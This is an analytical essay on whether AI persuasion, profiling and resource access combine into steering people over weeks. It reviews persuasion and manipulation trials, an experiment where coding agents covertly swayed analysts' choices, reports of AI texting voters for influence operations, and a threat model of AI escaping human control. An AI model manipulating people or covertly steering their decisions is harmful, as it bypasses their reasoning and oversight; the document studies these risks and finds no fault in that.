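# Do AI persuasion, profiling and access to resources add up to steering people for weeks?

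## What sustained steering is and what has to be joined to produce it

Large language models are programs that have learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue or answer text. They power chatbots and a growing range of software that acts on a user's behalf. Researchers have tested, mostly in separate studies, whether such systems can change people's minds, find out facts about them, and spend money or hire labour. Sustained steering is harder, because it means causing a person, over weeks or months, to take a series of actions toward a goal they would not otherwise have served. People disagree about whether the separate results show that AI systems can do this, partly because they use "influence" for both a shifted survey answer and a change in how someone spends their weekends.

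In a harmless case, a neighbourhood group gives an AI system the job of getting one volunteer to attend park clean-ups on six Saturdays in a row and to bring other people along. The volunteer has nothing against parks, but has never been to a clean-up and has no plan to go. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* documents a project in which AI systems recruited people for real clean-ups, so the job is plausible.

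A language model alone could not do this job, because it produces text only when something prompts it. It could not send a reminder on Thursday unless other software prompted it that day. The job needs an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Much of what turns a model into an agent is the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies memory, schedules, prompts and tools. For the park job, the scaffold might include a calendar, a file of notes on the volunteer, an email account and a payment card. A failure in week four could come from the model, if it wrote a tactless message, or from the scaffold, if it lost the note that the volunteer had moved house.

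### Adding time and a goal to influence

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, uses a broad definition of influence. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen defines it as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not.

Whether the agent influenced the volunteer depends on what the volunteer would otherwise have done. If a neighbour was about to talk the volunteer into going anyway, the agent's invitation had no influence. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the agent, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, they assign participants to groups by chance, which makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial of AI influence in which researchers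 recruit people, measure their starting attitude, assign them at random to a conversation with the AI or to a comparison without it, measure the attitude again, give them a chance to act on it, and debrief them. For the park, 100 people might hear from the agent while another 100 receive a leaflet. If 30 of the first group and 12 of the second came on all six Saturdays (the numbers are invented), the agent's effect would be the difference, 18 percentage points. The institute bases its own findings on trials like this.

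Its definition, though, doesn't require influence to last for any length of time or aim at any outcome, so one signature on one petition counts, and so does one gloomy afternoon. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which deals with AI agents acting on each other, adds the aim by defining influence capability as an agent's ability to steer another's behaviour, strategically and deliberately, towards an intended outcome. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how software can act deliberately without making any claim about an inner life. On its account, a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and a system that adapts to keep its hold on a person looks like one with a plan. An agent that switches to text messages when the volunteer stops opening emails is pursuing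 attendance, while sending the same email six times shows no such plan.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could try to shift a user gradually. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, comes closer to describing sustained steering. One of its thresholds covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" over the course of interactions. But the threshold sets no minimum duration, and the changed behaviour need not be a series of acts that serve one end.

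Sustained steering can happen without lies, secrecy or harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which has open aims and offers evidence the person can weigh. An agent that tells the volunteer exactly what it wants and gives good reasons could steer them as surely as one that invents a rat infestation. Whether a given case of steering is wrong is a separate question from whether it can happen.

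### What falls short of steering

A changed opinion is easily mistaken for steering because it is the easiest effect to measure. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100, had them discuss the topic with a model for at least five exchanges, and then asked again. A participant might move from 40 to 70 on the importance of clean parks and still never help clean one. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) draw on older persuasion research to distinguish opinions, the answers people usually give to a specific question, from attitudes, their inclination to approach or avoid something. They consider attitudes closer to actual behavior, and note that a person can seem persuaded without any lasting change in what they do.

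A single act of compliance goes further than agreement. Compliance is the share of people who carry out a requested action, and Akbulut and colleagues tested for something close to this by following the conversation with one commitment in principle and one of money. The volunteer's first Saturday would be an act of this sort. But a person may turn up once out of curiosity, politeness or because the weather is good. By the second Saturday they know what two hours of picking up wet paper is like, and the agent has to deal with whatever impression the first one left. Bringing friends is a larger commitment still, because the volunteer has to risk some of their own standing with them.

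The habit of using a chatbot gives an AI system a channel to a person, but that channel is not itself steering. Gausen points out that a system may use the rapport it has built to persuade more effectively. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose makers optimised it for the number of conversational turns in each session. Someone could talk to such a program every night for a year without doing anything different during the day. The distinction blurs when a company's goal is use of the product itself, because nightly use then serves that goal and technically meets the definition of steering. But the dispute is about whether AI can direct what people do outside the product, such as where they go on Saturdays, what they pay for and whom they recruit.

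### The three components

A component is one ability that researchers test on its own. Three of them carry most of the argument about steering.

Persuasion is the ability to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits persuasion to beliefs, while Akbulut and colleagues include behaviour, so two studies of persuasion may have measured different things. In the park case, persuasion is the message that makes spending a free Saturday morning on litter seem worthwhile, and the later message that makes asking a friend seem natural.

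Profiling is inferring or eliciting facts about a person that could be used to influence them. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one way to test it, a chat game in which a detective player asks questions to work out the gender of a target player, who may have instructions to deceive. An AI can play either part. The park agent would look for more everyday facts, such as that the volunteer works late on Fridays, has a bad knee and belongs to a running club. A test of profiling alone cannot show whether a message that draws on such facts persuades better than the best general message.

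Access to resources covers money, accounts, tools and other people's labour. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues envision agents that can use computing power and the internet, communicate with humans and other agents, and send and receive money. Software can't do physical tasks on its own, so agents call on people for them, as Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* explains. The park agent could order gloves and rubbish bags, and pay someone nearby to photograph the worst corner of the park on Friday.

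Testing parts like these separately is sensible. For the risk that AI systems escape human control, the AI Security Institute breaks a large capability into smaller ones, diagrams which depend on which, and builds tests for each. These tests show progress in more detail than a single pass-or-fail trial of the whole, but they don't show how the smaller capabilities work together.

### The functions that connect them

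Integration means joining components into one process that keeps its goal, stores information, checks results and adapts. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "system integration" to mean only combining a model with other software into a usable product, such as a chatbot with a content filter.) At least six functions join the components, and an AI system can do well on a test of persuasion, profiling or access to resources without any of them.

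The agent has to keep its goal. It must still be aiming for six Saturdays and some extra people in week five, after forty messages about the volunteer's knee, their job and the weather. If it is only making pleasant conversation by then, it has lost the goal, even if every conversation goes well.

Memory is a separate requirement, because an agent can keep its aim and still lose the facts. It needs a record that the volunteer came on the first Saturday, missed the second for a wedding, and was promised a lift to the third. If it asked in week three whether the volunteer had ever been to a clean-up, it would undo much of its earlier work.

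The agent also has to know the person's current state. A profile includes the fact that the volunteer is usually free on Saturday mornings, but not that they slept badly this week or have begun to find the reminders annoying. The agent has to ask about these things or infer them from shorter replies.

The agent then has to choose its next step. On the Thursday before the third clean-up, it might send a reminder, offer the lift again, suggest an easier task, ask about the running club, or say nothing. A message may be persuasive by itself and still be the wrong one to send that day.

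The agent must then check whether the act took place. A person who says "I'll be there" may not go, so the agent needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a sign-in sheet or confirmation from the organiser. Without it, the agent may plan the following weeks around visits that never happened.

The last function is recovery from mistakes. In the AI Digest project, according to a machine-written summary, the agents' documents gave an address that would have sent volunteers to a different park three miles away, and the agents then corrected dozens of files. A simple calculation shows how much recovery can matter. If the other five functions each have to work once a week for six weeks, and each of those 30 occasions independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance of no failures is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its failures in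 time, the chance that none goes unrepaired rises to about 47%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 86%. These figures are only illustrative, since real failures are not independent and a volunteer will forgive some of them.

Some health programs already perform several of these functions. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* (Brill, Vinay and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone chat program for older adults with early cognitive decline. Its long-term goal is their quality of life and cognitive health, and its daily target is one activity, such as a half-hour walk. In the early afternoon, at an hour the participant has picked, the program asks whether they have done the activity. If not, it asks whether they could do it later. It makes a suggestion only if they say yes, and in the evening it asks whether they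 followed it. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a stop-smoking program with the same structure. Its goal is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12, and every two waking hours it uses the person's reported stress to choose between an easy coping exercise, a harder one and no prompt.

The chat program of Brill and colleagues follows fixed rules, and participants mostly tap ready-made answers, so some of the connecting work does not need a language model. But the program relies on the participant's report of whether the walk happened, and it moves on to the next day's activity either way. Its users had also signed up to look after their health, which was presumably already their goal. Getting a reluctant volunteer to bring a sister-in-law to a muddy park would require working out much more along the way.

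### The inference and where people dispute it

The reasoning from separate results to sustained steering usually goes unstated. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Studies have shown each part: AI systems can persuade, profile and use resources.
2. Those parts are all that sustained steering needs.
3. Parts that work alone also work together.
4. So sustained steering is possible now.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Few people reject the first premise outright. The disagreement is over how much tailoring adds, how long changes of mind last, and whether the behavior of paid study participants carries over to ordinary life.

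The claim that the three parts are all that steering needs is much harder to defend. Taken literally, it seems false, because an agent that is excellent at persuading, profiling and paying people will not get far if it forgets the volunteer from one Saturday to the next. A defender can add the six connecting functions to the list of parts, but the first premise must then cover those functions too. Studies would have to have shown an AI system keeping to a goal, checking attendance and correcting its errors over weeks with a real person. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) observes that existing evaluations concentrate on manipulation in what models write, with comparatively little attention to compliance or to whether changed behaviour persists. The missing evidence may exist elsewhere, for example in tests of agents on long tasks that involve no persuasion, but someone would then have to argue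 that those results carry over to steering people.

People also dispute whether parts that work alone work together. A volunteer who realises that the agent has looked up their running club may feel watched and stop replying, so good profiling can undermine persuasion. Safety engineers study such problems with systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks beyond the failure of single components to how parts, people and surroundings interact to cause accidents. The AI Security Institute uses an adapted version to map the risks of autonomous systems. Interaction can also make the parts more effective. An agent that knows which mornings a volunteer is free has less persuading to do, so the whole could be stronger than separate tests of the parts suggest.

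"Possible" in the conclusion might mean that an agent could manage this once, with a cooperative volunteer, or that it could do so reliably with people who have other plans. The second claim needs far more evidence. Those who think the parts already suffice accept the whole inference, and usually count the connecting functions among the things current agents can do. Those who think joining the parts is the hard step reject the second premise, the third, or both. A third group accepts that a model may lack some of the connecting functions but denies that this matters much, because a calendar program can keep track of the Saturdays and a person at the park gate can count who came.

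## The case that the parts already suffice

People who think the parts already suffice point first to large trials in which AI systems moved people's opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale in conversations of about ten minutes. In newer trials, AI systems have also got people to sign petitions and give money. On this view, models can already use the tools needed for the rest of steering. An agent can read a calendar and a sign-in sheet, send a text message and buy gloves, and programmers connect models to such tools every day. Getting a volunteer to the park on six Saturdays would then take ordinary software work and no scientific advance.

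The argument is strongest when the agent doesn't have to succeed with any particular person. Suppose the neighbourhood group would welcome any regular helpers, and the agent writes to 2,000 residents. If 5% come to the first Saturday clean-up, and three quarters of each Saturday's helpers return for the next, about 24 people will come six times in a row (the numbers are invented). The agent will have steered those 24 people despite failing with nearly 99% of the residents, though any who would have come after getting a leaflet shouldn't be counted.

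Researchers who come close to this view make a more limited claim. Gausen, describing the AI Security Institute's trials with nearly 100,000 people, says of AI influence that "this isn't a future risk". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, conclude that "the question is no longer whether AI can out-persuade humans". Both statements are about influence, which in Gausen's sense can be a single changed belief. Concluding from them that AI can already steer people for weeks requires a further assumption, that an AI system can combine many such effects over that time toward one end. The trials behind these statements mostly measured the effect of short, separate conversations.

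### How far one conversation moves opinion

The institute ran the largest of these trials with several universities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

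The size of the model mattered less than its later training. Ten times the computing power was associated with about 1.6 more points of opinion change, while two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assume are the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. The researchers infer that people with little computing power could make highly persuasive systems, though the scoring model they used was a version of GPT-4o.

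The most persuasive of the eight prompts tested told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. The newer GPT-4o was less accurate under the facts prompt, with 62% of its claims correct, compared with 78% under the other prompts. A model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

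Participants could have left after two exchanges and still collected their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so money doesn't fully explain why they kept going. The fee did bring them to the conversation, though, and nobody is paying the park volunteer to read 25 facts about litter. The authors wonder whether people would keep up long, fact-heavy political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

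Lin and colleagues tested something nearer to a practical decision by having AI models argue for political candidates in experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such conversations "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions". As in the British trials, the models persuaded by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) points out that this leaves it unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign. The warning may have made participants harder to persuade, but they had also agreed to listen by joining the experiment, which could have made them easier to persuade. Voting intentions are also only survey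 answers, and people may vote differently.

Suspicion does seem to make AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports such an effect in three-round conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. A volunteer has far more time to become suspicious over six weeks than a participant has in ten minutes.

The 2026 trials compared newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, moved opinion by 6.9 points.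 The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 debaters and other members of the public, and none exceeded the AI's average.

Most of that advantage came from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had spent eight more hours training against it. A reminder on someone's phone has to be short, so the park agent would probably lose most of its advantage over a skilled human. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached debater, and most neighbourhood groups don't have anyone that persuasive. However, most of the effect had gone when the researchers contacted participants again months later.

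### From opinions to actions

The best evidence that AI persuasion changes behaviour comes from two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they said they wanted to sign, went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive the campaign's emails. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

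The same experiments show that it is risky to use opinion studies as evidence about action. The first compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination shifted opinion and how many signatures it collected. In the second, the facts-and-evidence prompt was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best prompt for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among several techniques, such as getting people to plan how they would act or building up from a small commitment to a larger one. That range is narrow and even the worst prompt worked, which supports the view that the parts already suffice, but the many opinion trials add less support than they first appear to.

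The effect on signing appeared mainly among people who already supported the cause but had not yet acted on it. That effect is useful to the park agent, whose volunteer doesn't object to parks. It is much less useful for recruiting people to a goal they dislike, because the agent would have to change their minds before getting them to act.

The contest with professional canvassers also tested behaviour through donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21p over a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The threefold difference is striking, but few people would miss £1. The researchers call the behaviour low-stakes and say AI's persuasiveness might differ for large or recurring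 donations. Volunteering for a sixth Saturday is more like making a recurring donation than giving away part of a £1 bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of them read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the AI, so the study measures what conversation adds to one-sided written arguments. In the public-policy version, participants could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus, or a local equivalent, to a campaign group. In the finance version, they could stake a bonus on an investment plan. In the health version, they could trade their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end, so their choices with the money were presumably sincere.

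The AI did best in finance, where it changed beliefs and made people more willing to stake the bonus. In public policy it changed beliefs and won more petition pledges, but had no significant effect on donations. In health it changed some beliefs but neither behaviour. So the only significant effect on money came when participants hoped to get more back, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving it away. Results also varied by country, with India differing most from the other two, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. In Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviours seen in the laboratory "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

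In all of these trials the researchers chose the goal, the subject and the moment of the conversation. The assigned goal is a weaker objection to this view than it looks, because someone who uses an agent to steer others also supplies its goal, as the neighbourhood group does. It matters more for the fear that an AI system might pick a target and a purpose by itself, which experiments with an assigned goal cannot test. Arranging the conversation is a harder gap to close, since participants in the petition trials had already agreed to talk before the AI wrote anything. The researchers who ran those trials suspect that the main bottleneck is getting people to engage at all.

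### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk with it, compared with people who read the cards. To measure propensity, they had another language model check every AI reply in the public-policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

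Researchers gave the AI a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations they told it to use manipulative cues, and in others they told it not to deceive people or invent information. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second, but the effects on what people in the public-policy task believed or did were not significantly different. The instruction to manipulate helped with some beliefs in finance and health, but more manipulation did not reliably make the AI more successful.

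People were less likely to change after appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change after the AI had disparaged other groups. These correlations don't prove that guilt backfires, because a model may well appeal to guilt when the person is already resisting.

Steering depends on how effectively an agent influences people. An agent might get a volunteer to the park for six weeks with friendly reminders and honest reasons, and a developer who counted manipulative cues would record nothing unusual. Another might send many guilt trips to someone who has stopped reading, and they would have no effect. In the comparison, an AI given a plain goal did about as well on public policy as one told to manipulate, which gives some support to the view that the parts suffice. Someone setting up an agent to steer people would not have to tell it to manipulate them.

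### Influence over professional decisions

The evidence so far comes from members of the public, who had only a few minutes for a subject they might not care about. Professionals might be harder to sway in their own field. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The analysts had to judge whether a fictional farm advice programme worked and whether to expand it. This involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would lean toward, and the agent had to make an honest case for it. The analysts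 did not know about the lean. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some analysts had already stated a preference before the agent argued its side. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that these analysts changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Few seemed aware of the influence, or at least few mentioned it. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but 15% mentioned the agent.

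This trial comes closer to steering than an opinion survey does, because the small decisions added up. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations from the agents' leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent that picked its leans with one recommendation in mind might therefore bring about that recommendation without arguing for it. The agents in the trial weren't doing this, because separate coin flips set their leans.

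Arguing openly for a conclusion worked less well. The agent's lean on the final recommendation shifted it by 17 points, but the result is uncertain, because a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the lean had no effect. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel explains in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* that by then the analysts had their own figures and a set threshold for success. It adds that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' leans, so everyday influence may be weaker.

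There are other reasons not to apply the 86% figure to the park. Both options were defensible, so an analyst lost little by going along with the agent. Half of those who worked with an agent had also finished within 65 minutes. The analysts had a reason to defer, because they were using the agent to get their own work done. A volunteer who gets an unexpected message about litter doesn't have that reason, and knows their own preferences for a Saturday better than any agent does.

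Expertise may still give some protection. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice with 240 participants, people who described themselves as more experienced moved less toward the AI's suggestion than less experienced people did, even though they rated the AI higher on moral trust. That comparison was exploratory too, but it is a reason to measure what people do with advice instead of asking whether they trust the adviser.

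### Joining the parts as routine engineering

If a model is persuasive enough to get people to come on the first Saturday, the remaining claim is that programmers can connect the parts without much difficulty. On paper, the scaffold is simple. A scheduling program wakes the model on Thursday, a messaging service sends what it writes, and another program updates the model's notes from Saturday's sign-in sheet. Each step needs a short piece of code or a call to an existing service.

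Anthropic has already run a similar system. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a marketplace in which Claude first interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each volunteer's agent. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the volunteers, who later met to hand over the goods, including a snowboard. One system had gathered facts about people, bargained for them and arranged exchanges that they carried out in person. But the agents bargained with each other, and the volunteers had already said they wanted to make these kinds of trades, so the agents didn't have to persuade any of them.

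Some organisations may have gone further. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their work on expert persuaders, cite reports of AI systems texting back and forth with voters and others on behalf of political campaigns and covert influence operations. That requires connecting a model to contact details and a messaging system, which organisations can evidently already do. But a campaign could run such a service for a whole season without getting any voter to do more than reply.

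Outside programming, practical experience with agents was still limited in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls by agents using Anthropic's public interface, while other industries were barely getting started. Joining parts together is easier in programming because an agent can run the code and see at once whether it works. The park agent has to wait until Saturday to see whether the volunteer it messaged on Thursday comes, and even then it can't tell whether the volunteer would have come anyway.

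That delay also makes it harder to train an agent for the job. The scoring model in the institute's large opinion trials was trained on more than 56,000 conversations, each with ratings taken minutes apart. An agent that used the same scores would choose messages for their effect on opinion, and in the petition trials that effect had no visible connection with action. An equivalent model for the park would need records of the messages thousands of volunteers received and the Saturdays each attended, and every record would take six weeks to collect. Defenders can reply that the agent needs no special training, since every prompt in the petition trials raised signing. That is a fair answer for the first Saturday. But by the fourth, rain is forecast and the volunteer has stopped answering messages, and none of these trials required an AI to persuade the same person to do the same thing four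 times.

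## The case that joining the parts is the hard step

Someone can accept every trial result on AI persuasion and still doubt that an AI system could direct a person's conduct for weeks. The trials show that a model can win a signature or a small donation in one sitting. Steering requires many steps to succeed in order with the same person, and mistakes from one week carry over into the next. Sceptics give four reasons for thinking this is much harder. First, the usual list of parts leaves out things that steering requires. Second, researchers tested the parts on different people under different conditions, so good results on each don't show that they work together. Third, small failures add up over many steps. Fourth, tests usually measure what a model can do under favourable conditions, whereas one bad message from the agent may make the park volunteer leave for good.

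The broadest expert statement of this view is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider how AI systems might escape human control. They list seven abilities that could matter, including persuasion, deception, inferring what people believe and want, and carrying out long-term plans. To escape, a system would have to use several of these in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Bengio and colleagues conclude that "this level of integration and robustness is beyond current systems".

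That judgement only partly applies to the park. It concerns systems that would have to overcome people trying to stop them, whereas the neighbourhood group wants its agent to succeed and can give it a calendar and a payment card. The judgement also rests on evidence published before December 2025. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which announced an update to the previous edition, had warned that the field moves too fast for one report a year.

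### What the list of parts leaves out

Many sceptics don't dispute that AI is persuasive. Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, grants in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that chatbots change opinions, but still thinks that elections skewed by AI persuasion are nowhere near happening. A persuasive message has to reach people who have little attention to spare, tend to be sceptical of political messages, and find reasons to discount information they disagree with. A more eloquent model wouldn't remove these obstacles. The park agent's reminder has to compete with everything else on the volunteer's phone on a Thursday evening, and it does nothing if the volunteer never opens it.

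In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections. Older sources of influence, including politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, mattered far more. This is good evidence against that year's predictions, which were largely about deepfakes, targeted advertising and misinformation, but weaker evidence about an agent that talks to one person for six weeks. National results can also miss steering on a smaller scale, because a campaign could steer several hundred people into knocking on doors every weekend without visibly changing who won.

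Bengio and colleagues give similar reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory. Distributing content often costs more than producing it, being wrong has worse consequences for people in real life than in a study, and competing views limit any one source's influence. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had widely shared the content. But that finding mainly concerns public posts, and an agent that works through private messages would leave much less for anyone to share or investigate.

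The sceptics also cite a case of real-world influence that points the other way. One study estimated that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints written by people. The AI complaints may have succeeded partly because companies normally read the complaints they receive, so the writers didn't have to compete for attention. If so, an agent with a guaranteed channel to its target, such as an employer's scheduling system, would avoid one of the main obstacles the sceptics describe.

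Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see the missing part as the work of turning a model into something people use. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates AI methods, the applications developers build from them, and the adoption of those applications, and argues that the three move at different speeds. In social media feeds, one of their examples, the models that choose posts have become increasingly general, but the software around them can still come to about a million lines of code. By this reasoning, a model that persuades people in trials is a method, and an agent that gets volunteers to a park for six weeks is an application that somebody still has to build and make reliable.

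Their conclusion that transformative effects will take decades is about whole economies, however. One neighbourhood group doesn't have to wait for the rest of the country to adopt anything. (The two sceptical sources also overlap, since Narayanan advised on the Safety Report and Kapoor helped to write it, so their agreement counts for less than it would from strangers.)

Derek Thompson quotes François Chollet, a French AI researcher, as saying more generally that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and therefore cannot do any 2022 job from start to finish. A whole job is a harder test than the park, because a translator or a customer support worker deals with hundreds of different requests, while the agent has one volunteer and one goal. But the separate trials don't show that AI can do without supervision, because the researchers supplied it.

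### Whether results from separate groups combine

The AI Security Institute's own studies tested people under very different conditions. Gausen describes one programme in which 16,000 people played deception games with AI systems and had a reason to withhold information if they thought their partner was an AI. The 77,000 people in the persuasion study had no such reason to be guarded. A third line of work looked at people who form relationships with AI and found that attachment and distress at separation can reinforce each other. Each study was designed for its own question, and no participant went through the whole process.

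The wider literature is just as mixed. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues select as representative, 108 participants worked with an AI that was trying to cause errors, and their error rate rose by 40 percentage points in half an hour. Another gave 1,506 people slanted AI suggestions while they wrote about social media for five minutes, and moved their beliefs by 13 points. One experiment measured errors and the other measured beliefs, so nobody can add the results together to forecast how a volunteer will spend six Saturdays.

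Even if all the results were in the same unit, they wouldn't be enough to work out how often all three parts succeed with the same person. Suppose an agent can learn useful facts from 60% of people, persuade 60% to come once, and get 60% to accept practical help such as a lift. If these are the same people each time, all three parts work on 60%. If the three are unrelated, the figure is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If they overlap as little as possible, there may be nobody on whom all three work. Results from separate studies fit all of these cases equally well. An agent's designer needs to know how often persuasion works on people the agent has already profiled, and how often help works on people it has already profiled and persuaded.

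Either pattern is believable. A sociable, trusting volunteer may be easy to learn about, easy to persuade and happy to accept a lift. Another may be easy to persuade because the agent has not yet asked any personal questions. The studies that tested the parts separately don't show which kind of person is more common. This objection is therefore a good reason to doubt confident claims that steering works, but it doesn't give us reason to believe that steering fails.

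### How small failures add up

The agents that Bengio and colleagues reviewed were known to struggle with long tasks. As tasks grew longer, agents often lost track of their progress and coped badly with surprises. Even a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an entire task, and a volunteer is far less predictable than a website.

The park agent has 30 steps to complete over six weeks, each with a 95% chance of success. Without repairs, all 30 succeed only about 21% of the time. If the agent notices and fixes four in five of its failures before they do harm, each step's success rate rises to 99%, and the whole task succeeds about 74% of the time (0.99^30). The table extends the calculation to twelve weeks.

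| Failures repaired in time | Success per step | Whole of six weeks (30 steps) | Whole of twelve weeks (60 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Half | 97.5% | 47% | 22% |
| Four in five | 99% | 74% | 55% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 86% | 74% |

An agent that looks very reliable in a short test can therefore be unreliable over a few months. To have a 90% chance of completing 30 steps, it could have only about one unrepaired failure in every 285 steps.

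These figures assume that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. That is doubtful with real people, because some volunteers are easier to steer than others. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99% of steps with three quarters of volunteers and at 83% of steps with the rest. The average is still 95%, but the agent now gets through all 30 steps with about 56% of volunteers, because the failures are concentrated in a minority of cases. Trust has a similar effect, since a volunteer who has enjoyed three clean-ups will probably forgive a late reminder before the fourth.

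The software tests that Bengio and colleagues cite show signs of this. The best agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 25 minutes. If their chance of failing were the same in every minute, their success rate would have fallen to 50% on tasks of about 78 minutes. It actually fell to 50% at just over two hours, and newer agents manage much longer tasks. Simply multiplying the chances of success was therefore too pessimistic even for programming, where no one overlooks mistakes.

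Assuming that the steps are independent can also make the forecast too optimistic. Each Saturday the volunteer gives up may leave them feeling that they have done their share, which makes the next step harder. Some failures also can't be repaired. If every message has a 2% chance of making the volunteer feel watched and quit, about 45% of volunteers will have quit after 30 messages, however well the agent does everything else. An agent that hides something from the volunteer is more exposed to this than one that is open about its aim, because discovery would cast doubt on everything it had said before.

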